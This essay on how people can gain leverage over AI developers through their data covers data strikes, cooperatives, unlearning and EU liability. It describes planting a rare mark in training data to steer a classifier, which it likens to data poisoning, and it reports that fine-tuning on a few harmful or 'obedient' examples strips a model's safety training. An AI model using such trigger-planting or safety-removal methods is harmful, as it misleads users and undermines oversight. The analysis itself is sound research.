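The developers of Apertus left pages from some websites out of its training data because they chose to respect the owners' wishes. People can influence a less willing developer only by making the loss of their data harmful to it.

One person gains little leverage by withholding training data. Someone who has written a million words online has produced roughly 1.3 million word-pieces. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained the public part of a research model on a trillion word-pieces, so this person could have supplied about one in every 770,000 of them. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) point out in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that an individual who threatened to withhold data would have "effectively no bargaining power".

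A group has bargaining power if the developer can't get equally useful data elsewhere. Scarcity helps, as it did when Te Hiku refused to sell its recordings. Freshness also helps, because old data doesn't cover today's traffic or a new television series. But even a large group is easy to replace if other people's data contains the same patterns. The group must also be able to stop the developer from getting its data, which the Reddit collective couldn't do because Reddit was selling the same posts.

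### Data strikes

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated what happens when people withdraw their ratings from a film recommendation service. In a data strike, users delete their data but keep using the service, while in a boycott they leave it altogether. The simulations used two sets of real ratings from the website MovieLens, one from about 6,000 users and the other from about 138,000. The researchers measured hits, which are recommended films that the user had rated highly.

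When 30 percent of users in the smaller set went on strike, hits fell from 77.4 to 76.7 percent. This small drop wiped out half the benefit of personalisation, since giving everyone the same unpersonalised list would have lowered hits by only 1.4 points. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalisation is worth $1 billion to Netflix. A boycott of the same size cut hits to 53.9 percent, mostly because people who leave see no recommendations.

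In the larger set, a 30 percent strike removed 37 percent of the benefit, mostly because the strikers themselves no longer got personal recommendations. Users who weren't on strike lost 25.4 percent of the benefit in the smaller set but only 4.2 percent in the larger one, where the remaining ratings still showed most of the same tastes.

The 4.2 percent figure is the better guide to the effect of a strike against a base model. A recommender needs a user's own ratings to serve that user well, but a chatbot can answer people who contributed nothing to its training, so strikers would have to make the model worse for everyone.

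A 30 percent strike is also optimistic. Vincent and colleagues chose that size because surveys in Europe and the US found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had at some point boycotted or bought a product for political reasons. Those people had joined many different campaigns, and no organiser could expect to recruit them all for one.

Smaller groups with unusual tastes can do more damage, but mainly to people like themselves. When half the women in the smaller set went on strike, the other women lost 0.38 percent of their hits, compared with 0.09 percent for everyone else. Speakers of a rare dialect might likewise have power over a speech recogniser, but their strike would mostly harm other speakers of the dialect.

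A strike is also weaker if the company has already trained its model. *Data Leverage* (2020) argues that the effect of a strike depends on how far regulation can force companies to retrain or delete models regularly. Otherwise, strikers have to wait until the old model becomes outdated.

Waiting may not help a group that withholds data either. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for particular skills from models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules and web text, among others. One chess model had no explicit training in how to respond to check, yet it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had. When later given the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would have needed, and that fraction shrank as they improved at everything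 else. They learned a control rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, so their advantage wasn't just faster learning in general. A model with seven billion weights regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

This hurts a group whose data teaches a skill, such as reading old handwriting. It matters less to a group whose data records facts, because a model can't learn what a patient told a nurse yesterday by improving at a skill such as chess.

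People can also give their data to a company's competitor, which Vincent and Hecht (2021) call "conscious data contribution". This may suit a cooperative better than a strike because the competitor can be a model the members run themselves.

### Changing the data instead of withholding it

A group can have far more effect with the same amount of data if its members all change their data in the same way. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. Their theory covers classifiers, which are models that assign a label to each input. The members add a rare mark to their data, such as unusual punctuation, and give all of it the label they want. They hope the classifier will then give that label to any input that contains the mark.

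For a classifier that always picks the label best supported by its training data, the group's success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

- α is the group's share of the population whose data trains the classifier.
- S(α) is the probability that the classifier gives the group's label to a randomly chosen person's data once it carries the mark.
- ξ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark.
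- Δ measures how strongly ordinary data can oppose the group. Among marked inputs, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and the probability of the group's label.

The fraction (1 − α) / α in the formula is the number of ordinary examples for each of the group's examples. Only ordinary examples with the mark lower the group's guaranteed success rate, and only to the extent that they favour another label. Suppose a group has 1 percent of the data and the worst possible Δ of 1. If one in 1,000 ordinary examples has the mark, the group succeeds at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90 percent, of the time. If one in 100 has it, the guarantee drops to 1 percent. A group would therefore do well to look for a rarer mark before recruiting more members. A less accurate classifier weakens the guarantee, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024.

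They tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each CV with up to ten computing skills. The simulated members inserted a small dash every 20 words and changed their skill label. This worked consistently with well under 0.5 percent of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the CVs that already had the target label, which was 1 to 5 percent of all the data. Even then, the model included the target skill among its tags but didn't reliably rank it first.

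The group controls only how the classifier treats marked inputs, so a CV without the dash gets the same treatment as before. The technique is close to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples to make a model misbehave. Hardt and colleagues regard the technique as legitimate when people use it to pursue their own interests, but a company may ban or filter the marked data. If a cooperative hopes to sell data to the same company, using the technique would also damage its reputation for supplying clean data.

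Later work supports the main finding but shows that a group's effect depends heavily on coordination. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that people could increase recommendations of a song by adding it to many playlists, with little effect on the rest of the service, while altering one playlist did almost nothing. According to *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group can do worse than one half its size if its data is four times as noisy. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops ways for members to estimate their effect from pooled data before they take the risk of acting.

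Several groups may act at once. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) extended the bounds to this case and checked them on synthetic and US Census data. Groups that use the same mark for the same label help one another, but they hinder one another if they want different labels.

Privacy protection also makes collective action harder. With differential privacy, a developer limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise during training. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) found on four datasets that stronger privacy required a larger group. Members who ask for this protection give up some of their influence. A company could use privacy as an excuse to resist collective action, although the added noise would make its own model less accurate. The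 paper found no evidence that any company had done this.

All of these results concern classifiers and recommenders, so they don't establish, for example, how many people it would take to make a chatbot less flattering.

### FlexOlmo's removable modules

Strikers would have more leverage if they could remove their data from a finished model. Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, designed FlexOlmo to allow this. It is a mixture of experts, a model made up of several modules and a router that chooses which of them process each word-piece.

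1. The developer trains a model with seven billion weights on public web text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second module, which starts as a copy of parts of the public model. The owner trains only this module and its entry in the router, on private data, and leaves everything else frozen. The new module thus learns to work alongside the public one.
3. The owners send back their modules but not their data. The developer puts the modules into one model and joins up the router entries, each of which represents the kind of text its module handles. This needs no further training, though a little extra training of the router on public data improves the results.
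4. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and router entry.

Shi and colleagues tried this with seven collections that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses about 20 billion of them at a time.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven modules |
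|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 11 scores | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average rises by about 24 percent, less than the 41 percent Shi and colleagues report. When they removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news, and its other scores hardly changed.

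These scores are a rough guide to bargaining power. The owners of the mathematics and code collections could ask for a lot, because the public model is nearly useless at both. The Reddit collection looks much less valuable, because a model trained further on it alone did worse than the public model on nine of the 11 scores. The collection may still help when combined with the others, but Shi and colleagues did not publish a test of the full model without it.

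Keeping the data separate lowers the model's quality somewhat. In a smaller test with three private collections, the modular model averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 but used about twice as much computing. A developer who could get the data outright would therefore have a reason to refuse modules.

Removing a module leaves the public model in place, along with any copies of the owner's texts in its training data. Anyone who has already downloaded the module can keep using it, and other developers may have trained models on its answers. Somebody may also have extracted private text before the removal. When Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it produced close copies of 0.7 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent for a model not trained on the collection. They recommend differential privacy for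 sensitive data.

The guarantee also belongs to whoever trained the module, not to each person whose data went into it. If a cooperative trains one module on 20,000 members' messages, a majority can withdraw the module, but a member who leaves has to ask the cooperative to retrain it without their messages. Because the developer runs the combined model, the cooperative needs a contract that obliges the developer to delete the module on request.

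### Deleting data from an ordinary model

Each text used to train an ordinary model changes weights that other texts also change, so the model has no separate module to remove. The reliable way to remove data is to retrain the model without it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but says it is too expensive for modern language models.

Developers therefore turn to approximate deletion, which aims for a model that behaves nearly as if it had never seen the data. In one method, they adjust the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, the reverse of normal training, while protecting the model's performance on everything else. The data may still leave traces. Researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, but later studies found that some knowledge of them remained. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how people can recover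 supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that it is also hard to tell whether a model has lost the information or just stopped repeating it. Researchers can test an unlearning method with facts about invented authors, because they can compare the result with a model that never saw those facts. A group that wants its data out of a commercial base model has no such model to compare against.

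Like Marta, a group that uses its legal right to erasure may therefore get only a model that is less likely to repeat the group's data and a promise to leave that data out of the next model.

### Two plans for bargaining at scale

Chan and colleagues proposed that a country with many AI developers, such as the US or the UK, set up a national public data trust. The trust would scrape the web, add data from user accounts and from workers who rate AI answers, and license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Part of the income from an image generator might go to a fund for artists. The trust could also require audits of the models.

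The trust would have to check that developers used only its data. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding secret questions and answers in the collection, so that a model's ability to answer them would show it had been trained on that data. Developers would also hand over snapshots of their weights, and the trust would rerun parts of the training to check whether its data led from one snapshot to the next. But Chan and colleagues accept that there may be no reliable way to hide the answers, that the reruns would be expensive, and that a developer with its own computers might deploy a different model.

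The trust would give individuals little control. Its trustees would represent a range of social groups and report to the legislature, but the proposal gives citizens no vote on licences. Chan and colleagues also consider a law that would move users' data into the trust whether or not they asked for it.

RadicalxChange, a foundation that worked on the UK choirs' scheme, starts with data that isn't public. In its *Sectoral Data Bargaining*, people in one field would produce a dataset that developers can't find elsewhere, and a trusted intermediary would negotiate over it or train its own models. Each person would have the right to opt out of the intermediary. RadicalxChange and OpenMined, another foundation, are also building an intermediary for news organisations, which includes a tool to control who may train on their articles.

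*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the economic case for such bodies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, however much it cost to produce. Producers can get a better price if they control access together. They could also negotiate over how developers use models trained on their information, which matters more for personal AI than the price.

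Scraping is a bigger problem for the public trust than for the sectoral bodies. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping would be infeasible and would harm research and archiving, so developers could collect the same pages themselves. Developers would need another reason to use the trust, such as a law requiring its permission for commercial training or a label like Fair Trade that customers cared about. RadicalxChange avoids much of this by using unpublished data, but a newspaper has to publish its articles to sell them.

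Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training, threatens both plans. Chan and colleagues recognised this in 2023 and recommended setting up the trust early, while human data still mattered. Marosi and Antal's results make this more urgent because they suggest developers will need less of the data a group controls. New facts should keep their value longest, since a model can't invent accurate reports of recent events, such as a council meeting held this morning.

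Both plans also need people to join when they could leave the work to others. Hardt and colleagues offer a simple model of this free-riding. Joining costs c, members get a benefit S(α), and outsiders get a fraction γ of that benefit. A self-interested person joins only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose complete success is worth 1 and joining takes away 0.2. If outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group's success exceeds 0.4. If outsiders get 90 percent, success would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because complete success is only 1. The public trust is close to the second case, because its funds would help people who had kept their data out. Compulsory transfer would solve this problem, but it would remove people's ability to refuse consent.

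A sectoral body can reserve its payments for members, but a developer could break it up by offering some of them a better deal, which the right to opt out would let them accept. That right also protects members from a bad intermediary, so the body would do better to require a few months' notice before members opt out than to abolish the right.

Competition law may stop a sectoral body before any of this happens, since rival publishers who agree on common terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues fear this risk will discourage producers from organising, and ask regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission for a safe harbour, a rule stating which joint bargaining is lawful. They also accept that a very large alliance could harm the market. A public trust would have an advantage over a private alliance because the statute creating it could set out its powers.

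### A small share of a base model or all of an adapter

Carys's adapter learned only from her own letters, so in Hardt and colleagues' terms, her α is 1. She can change how it writes by choosing different letters, without needing anyone to join her. If she holds the files, she can also delete the adapter and train a new one without the letters she regrets including, so she doesn't need to rely on approximate deletion.

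But her letters give her no influence over the base model, which determines much of what her assistant knows and which requests it refuses. The base model's owner can also withdraw it. She could bargain over these things only as part of a group whose data the owner wanted.

Such a group would probably ask for royalties first, but each member's share might be very small. If its members have adapters, it should consider trading its data for better terms on the base model instead. The most useful term would require the model's owner to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, who must release it to the group if the owner stops running the model.

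## How much control members have had in older cooperatives

A group that wins better terms from an AI company still has to decide how to use them, and its managers may not do what the members want. Rural electric cooperatives, credit unions and building societies have had this problem for decades. Each member has one vote, so large holders can't take control as they often do in token voting, but members may still not vote.

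### Who votes in electric cooperatives and credit unions

Rural electric cooperatives began bringing power to American farms in the 1930s, when private utilities thought rural lines would be unprofitable. About 900 of them now serve 42 million people. Smith (2026) explains in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* that federal and state governments mostly leave them alone because they assume members will oversee them. But more than 70 percent of the cooperatives have voter turnout below 10 percent, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016). From 2006 to 2011, turnout at Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii averaged 31 percent, among the highest in the country. It averaged 4 percent at the Roanoke cooperative in North Carolina, though that cooperative has a good record of helping its poorer members.

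Low turnout helps directors stay in office. If too few members attend for a valid election, the incumbents usually keep their seats. Smith points out that when the required number is low, a few of the directors' allies at the meeting can carry the vote. *Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) describes officers who hired relatives and directors who did business with their own cooperatives, while members had little financial reason to watch them.

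Voting figures for credit unions are especially relevant because Hardjono and Pentland wanted credit unions to look after personal data. At Marine Federal Credit Union in North Carolina, only about 500 of 107,000 members voted for directors before it introduced electronic ballots, according to Gilpatrick. Filson's *Democracy and Voting in Credit Unions* reports a merger vote at a credit union with $2.1 billion in assets. Of its 157,655 members, 7,331 voted and only 473 opposed the merger. Both turnouts were far below READ-COOP's 29 percent.

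Members who don't vote may be content. *A Question of Power*, published in Southern Changes, reports that the manager of a Mississippi electric cooperative whose directors reappointed themselves without elections called poor attendance "a vote of confidence in the board". The chair of Kauai's board was more careful, telling the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that members might be satisfied, might have given up, or might not feel able to judge the candidates. Kauai's turnout rises when electricity is expensive or an issue is contentious, so some members seem to vote only when more is at stake.

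A cooperative's size probably affects turnout too. *2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative* (Berner and Liang, 2025), a survey of 436 American cooperatives, reports turnout of more than 80 percent in worker cooperatives but only about 10 percent in consumer cooperatives. The median worker cooperative had seven members, and the median consumer cooperative had 8,900. Workers also have their jobs at stake. A large cooperative for personal AI models would be more like the consumer cooperatives.

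### What one vote is worth

A single vote decides a yes-or-no question only if everyone else's votes are tied. Suppose there are n other voters, where n is even, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance of a tie is

P = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / (πn))

Here C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose exactly half of the voters. The chance falls with the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the number of voters halves it. If opinion is not evenly split, the chance falls much faster.

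| Other voters | Chance of deciding the result, evenly split | Chance if each voter is 52 percent likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| 500 | 3.6 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.8 percent | about 1 in 376,000 |

If a member would gain $100 from the right result, her vote is worth about 80 cents to her among 10,000 evenly split people, compared with $11 among 50. She may still vote out of duty or loyalty, but she has little reason to spend an evening comparing base models first.

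An organised group has a much better chance of deciding a vote than a member acting alone, especially when turnout is low. If every other voter is equally likely to vote either way, 50 members who vote together will win over 98 percent of the time against 500 others, but only about 69 percent of the time against 10,000. Reformers can use this advantage, and so can a board that fills the meeting with its employees.

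### The building societies that became companies

Many members of British building societies voted to give up ownership. A building society takes savings and lends them out as mortgages, and its savers and borrowers own it. The Building Societies Act 1986 allowed members to turn a society into a company. Abbey National's members did this in 1989, and Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Woolwich and Northern Rock followed in 1997. By the end of 2000, when Bradford & Bingley converted, ten societies had joined the stock market or been sold to another company.

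Members had good reason to agree, because they received shares or cash. Halifax alone gave shares to more than seven million people, and even the smallest allocation was worth over £1,000. Earlier generations had helped build the reserves that made these payments possible, and people who might have joined later lost that chance without having a vote. None of the ten societies is still an independent bank. The government nationalised Northern Rock in 2008 and took over Bradford & Bingley's mortgages later that year.

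Nationwide's members narrowly rejected conversion in 1998. Since November 1997, the society had required new members to assign any windfall to charity, so nobody could profit by joining just to vote for a payout. But keeping ownership did not give members a say in every large decision. In 2024, Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion without a member vote.

American credit unions could convert with much less support. In 2003, a credit union could become a thrift, a kind of savings bank, if a majority of those voting approved, however few members voted. Credit Union Times (2003) reported on a bill that would require at least 20 percent of members to vote, under which just over 10 percent of the membership could still have converted a credit union.

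An AI company could make a similar offer to a cooperative that holds valuable letters and adapters. The members might reasonably accept, but those who voted no would also lose their cooperative. Founders who want to prevent this should copy Nationwide's charity rule before anyone makes an offer, because members will find it harder to give up a windfall once they know its size.

### Hansmann's theory and the problem of different tastes

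The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has the best-known theory of why some businesses belong to their customers or suppliers and others to investors. As Jeter and colleagues summarise his 1996 book, *The Ownership of Enterprise*, the most efficient owners are the group that makes the sum of two costs as small as possible:

- what it costs the people who don't own the business to deal with it in the market
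- what it costs the owners to own it.

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, divides the second cost into bearing risk, controlling managers and making decisions together.

Growers of cranberries or oranges often face only a few buyers, who can force down the price, so not owning the distributor is expensive. Owning it together is fairly easy because the growers live near one another and all want the highest price for the same crop. Cooperatives are less successful for crops where the growers' interests differ. Hansmann applies the same reasoning to electricity. Rural customers had similar needs and would otherwise have faced a monopoly. City customers differed more, which partly explains why electric cooperatives are rare in cities.

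Jeter and colleagues accept much of this but think Hansmann pays too little attention to bad management. Nearly all members of rural electric cooperatives wanted cheap, reliable power, yet many still lost control of their boards. Similar interests make it easier for members to agree, but somebody still has to make the managers comply. The cooperatives also exist largely because of the government's political decision to lend them money after private utilities refused to build the lines, so their survival is weak evidence that they are efficient. Hansmann himself accepts that managers can keep an outdated form of ownership going.

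Members can disagree about even one simple product. For decades, State Employees' Credit Union in North Carolina offered everyone the same low interest rate on a loan. Its board then introduced risk-based lending, under which borrowers with worse credit generally pay more. In 2023 members elected three challengers to the board. At the next contested election, all four incumbents won, with 67 percent of the votes, according to CUSO Magazine's *Almost 100,000 Members Vote in SECU Election*. Credit Union Times (2024) interpreted the result as approval of the new policy. Roughly 94,000 people voted, a record for a credit union board election but only about 3 percent of the members.

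Nearly all people who use AI assistants would like privacy, a low price and plenty of notice before a model disappears. They differ much more over how an assistant should behave. For example, some members want warmth that others find irritating. If members had to settle such questions by majority vote, the difficulty of making decisions collectively could easily outweigh what they gained by leaving a company.

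### Decisions for one member and decisions for everyone

A cooperative doesn't need a vote on most of this. Members have to decide together when one person's choice affects the others, or when the cooperative can't afford to offer several options.

| Decision | Who can take it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, standing instructions and contents of the memory store | Each member | Other members' assistants stay the same |
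| Which of her own letters train her adapter | Each member, subject to other people's rights | The adapter serves only her |
| Which base models to run | All members, or a smaller group that pays | Each extra model costs money |
| Security rules and changes to a shared bank of adapter components | All members | A mistake affects everyone |
| Sale or conversion of the cooperative | All members, preferably by a large majority | The losing side can't keep the old arrangement |

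Letting a smaller group pay for what it wants is often a good alternative to a vote. Renting one data-centre GPU costs $1,460 a month by the earlier estimate, so 500 members who preferred an old model could keep it running for about $3 each a month. The other 9,500 members would only have to allow it.

MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, makes a similar division. People who store data there decide individually whether a research project may use it, so their control over their own records doesn't depend on how many members vote. Fink notes that they can change or withdraw that permission at any time. Someone can use a MIDATA account without joining the cooperative, but only members vote on how to run it.

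Funding is a harder problem for MIDATA. It charges for membership and aims to earn income from outside users of the data, but like the data unions, it has to attract many participants first. Fink found little research on how well governance works in data cooperatives, and turnout figures for MIDATA's general assembly are hard to find. MIDATA is good evidence that individual consent is practical, but not that members control the managers.

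Driver's Seat, an American cooperative for ride-hail and delivery drivers, put into practice something close to Hardjono and Pentland's example of drivers who compare their pay. Its app recorded drivers' work across different companies and helped them calculate their hourly earnings after expenses. The cooperative also aimed to sell aggregated findings to organizations such as city transport agencies and share the profits with members. A driver could benefit from the pay calculations without ever voting, but selling findings from everyone's trips was a decision for the cooperative.

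### What can discipline managers when few people vote

The right to leave may protect members better than a vote, since a member can use it without persuading anyone else. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that savers discipline the managers of mutual institutions by making withdrawals, which leave the managers with less money to control. American credit unions have generally charged less than banks for car loans even though few of their members vote. That fits the argument, although their exemption from federal income tax accounts for part of the difference. A household can't easily leave its electric cooperative, because nobody else runs a line to the house. An AI cooperative would be closer to a credit union than to an electric cooperative if members could take their adapters with them and use the same open-weight base elsewhere.

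Board elections also impose some discipline, mostly after something has gone wrong. In 2011, after revelations about the directors of a Hawaii credit union, 13,500 members voted, 25 percent more than the year before, and removed the chair (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2011). At Pedernales, a Texas electric cooperative, members and local newspapers exposed large payments to managers and directors. Members then elected reformers who opened up meetings and records, but only after pressure from the press, legislators and the courts had forced the leadership out.

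A challenger who loses can still influence a board. In 2009 the musician Randy Wilson ran for the board of Jackson Energy in Kentucky, the first person to oppose an incumbent in the cooperative's 71 years. He lost 740 to 151. The cooperative soon banned the proxy votes that had helped defeat him. It also tested his main proposal, which was to let members repay the cost of energy-saving improvements through their bills. A newcomer beat an incumbent there in 2013.

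Elections can't give members control if seats go uncontested. Berner and Liang found that 55 percent of cooperatives with elected boards had not held a contested election in three years. Only 12 percent of the organisations they approached took part, and chief executives completed most of the surveys, so the true figure could be higher. Coast Central Credit Union in California went nine years without a contest. Lost Coast Outpost reported that when a slate of challengers ran, the two incumbents they hoped to unseat won re-election, but the annual meeting drew 60 to 70 members, far more than in recent years.

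Choosing panel members at random avoids having to find candidates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends councils and juries for AI companies and cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as an effective and popular example. That council, in the country's German-speaking region, makes recommendations that the regional parliament must consider but can reject. It is evidence that ordinary people will do this work, but it doesn't show that a panel can control a manager who resists.

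If a cooperative draws a panel of 51 people at random from 10,000 members, each panellist has about an 11 percent chance of casting the deciding vote on a question that splits the members evenly. That gives her a reason to study the question, particularly if the cooperative pays for her time. If 60 percent of all members support a proposal, a majority of the panel will support it about 93 percent of the time, assuming that nobody changes their mind. The panel will sometimes disagree with the majority of members, so members should be able to demand a full vote on its most important decisions.

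Delegated votes, or proxies, have the most mixed record. They let a busy member give her vote to someone who follows the issues, but boards have often collected the votes for themselves. At Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia, one candidate in the 2021 board election won 3,613 members' votes, more than twice as many as anyone else. The board then cast 6,049 proxies for the candidate in third place, who took the seat. Citizens' Electric in Missouri had turnouts above 90 percent, probably because a committee could vote on behalf of members who had once used a proxy and had not returned a ballot since.

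Banning proxies also has a drawback. Jeter and colleagues point out that members who can't attend the annual meeting lose their say if the cooperative votes only there. Oklahoma State University Extension's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative* cites average participation of just over 6 percent in cooperatives. In investor-owned companies, about 13 percent of stockholders vote, but proxies bring the proportion of shares voted to around 30 percent. A cooperative could get some of the benefit of proxies by letting members vote online or delegate their vote to a named member for one meeting at a time, and by counting a blank proxy as no vote instead of giving it to the board.

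## Who is responsible for a collectively owned model and who can stop it

Only members can vote out a bad board, so an outsider harmed by a member's assistant needs an organisation to complain to and perhaps sue. In the European Union, the first candidate is whoever counts as the provider.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts most duties on providers and fewer on deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's definitions with this July's changes. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

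Suppose Marta's cooperative has no dealings with outside data users, so it can train and run adapters itself. It becomes a provider when it adds an adapter for each member to an open-weight base model and offers the result under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a similar example, in which a company modifies somebody else's system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. The original provider keeps its own responsibilities.

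Marta decides what her assistant writes and to whom. The Commission interprets authority as responsibility for such decisions, with or without technical control, so Marta probably has that authority. She isn't a deployer if she writes only private letters, but if she also uses the assistant for translations that she invoices, she is a deployer for that work.

The cooperative can't rely on the exclusion for personal use, which covers only the duties of natural persons as deployers. A provider therefore keeps its duties even if every user is a private individual.

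A personal assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the cooperative's main duties concern transparency. They have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). If Marta's agent emails Jonas to rearrange a dinner, it has to disclose that it is an AI and, in the Commission's view, that it is acting for Marta. If Marta checks the agent's draft and sends it herself, the cooperative doesn't have to arrange this disclosure.

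The cooperative must also put a machine-readable mark on text the assistant generates, with an exception for standard editing. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. Open-source licensing doesn't remove these duties. The Commission encourages developers of base models to build the marking in, but if they haven't, the cooperative has to add it.

The cooperative would have more duties if it offered its models for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The rules for high-risk AI will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

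### When fine-tuning makes a new general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A cooperative that fine-tunes such a model rarely acquires these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The threshold is indicative, and the guidelines are not binding.

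Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each word-piece: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a model with eight billion weights, fine-tuning on 10 million word-pieces takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

while training the original on 15 trillion word-pieces takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

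A third of the second figure is 2.4 × 10²³, or 500,000 times the first. To use that much computing, the cooperative would have to fine-tune on five trillion word-pieces. An adapter takes even less computing than the formula gives, because the developer doesn't have to calculate changes to the frozen weights.

If the cooperative can't find out or estimate how much computing went into an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 70,000 times what this fine-tuning needs. The base model's licence is a more realistic risk. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a cooperative that builds the model into its assistant and offers that assistant in the EU counts as the model's provider, however little training it did.

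The one-third test is sensible for paperwork, since training a model on Marta's letters doesn't call for a new copyright policy. But it is a poor guide to safety, because training on even a few examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act gives regulators powers over a provider, but an injured person who wants compensation needs a different law. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software, including AI. According to Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault and lets people claim for psychological harm. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* states that the new rules apply only to products that a business first supplies or puts to use on or after December 9, 2026.

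Each EU country has to put the directive into national law by December 9. Germany's parliament passed its bill in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A cooperative that sells the assistant under its own name probably counts as its manufacturer. If the assistant tells Marta to take the wrong dose of a medicine and she falls ill, she has to show that the assistant was defective and caused her illness, but not that the cooperative was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The bylaws can't exclude this liability, so the other members end up paying through their dues or the cooperative's insurance. The directive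 doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the extra cost when an agent books an expensive flight.

Two features of collective ownership increase the cooperative's liability. If a developer gave away the base model outside any commercial activity, the cooperative is liable for defects in the base as well as in its adapters. Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software. Members who keep an old model running because they are fond of it therefore need to budget for maintenance as well as a GPU.

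The holder's legal form determines whose money is at risk. An English trust is not a legal person, so the trustee signs the contracts and outsiders sue the trustee. The trustee can normally recover the cost from the trust fund, but if the fund consists of a drive, some copyrights and several contracts, the trustee could have to pay most of a large claim personally. The trust deed can protect a merely careless trustee from claims by the beneficiaries, but not from claims by outsiders. A group would therefore do well to appoint a limited company as trustee and insure it.

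Registered cooperatives and foundations are legal persons, and a cooperative's members usually risk only what they paid for their shares. An unregistered DAO offers less protection. In 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that large investors in Lido DAO, including Paradigm, were general partners. General partners can be personally liable for the organisation's debts.

### What fine-tuning and memory do to safety

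Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. On 330 requests that the model should have refused, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

Two of their other experiments are closer to what a cooperative would do. Ten examples that taught the model to be an absolutely obedient assistant, with no harmful content in them, raised the rate to about 87 percent. An ordinary set of instructions and answers raised it from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. A member who wants an assistant that never argues could therefore do damage without intending to. These are old models, and the results don't show how training on ten years of letters would affect a new one, but they are a good reason to test every adapter.

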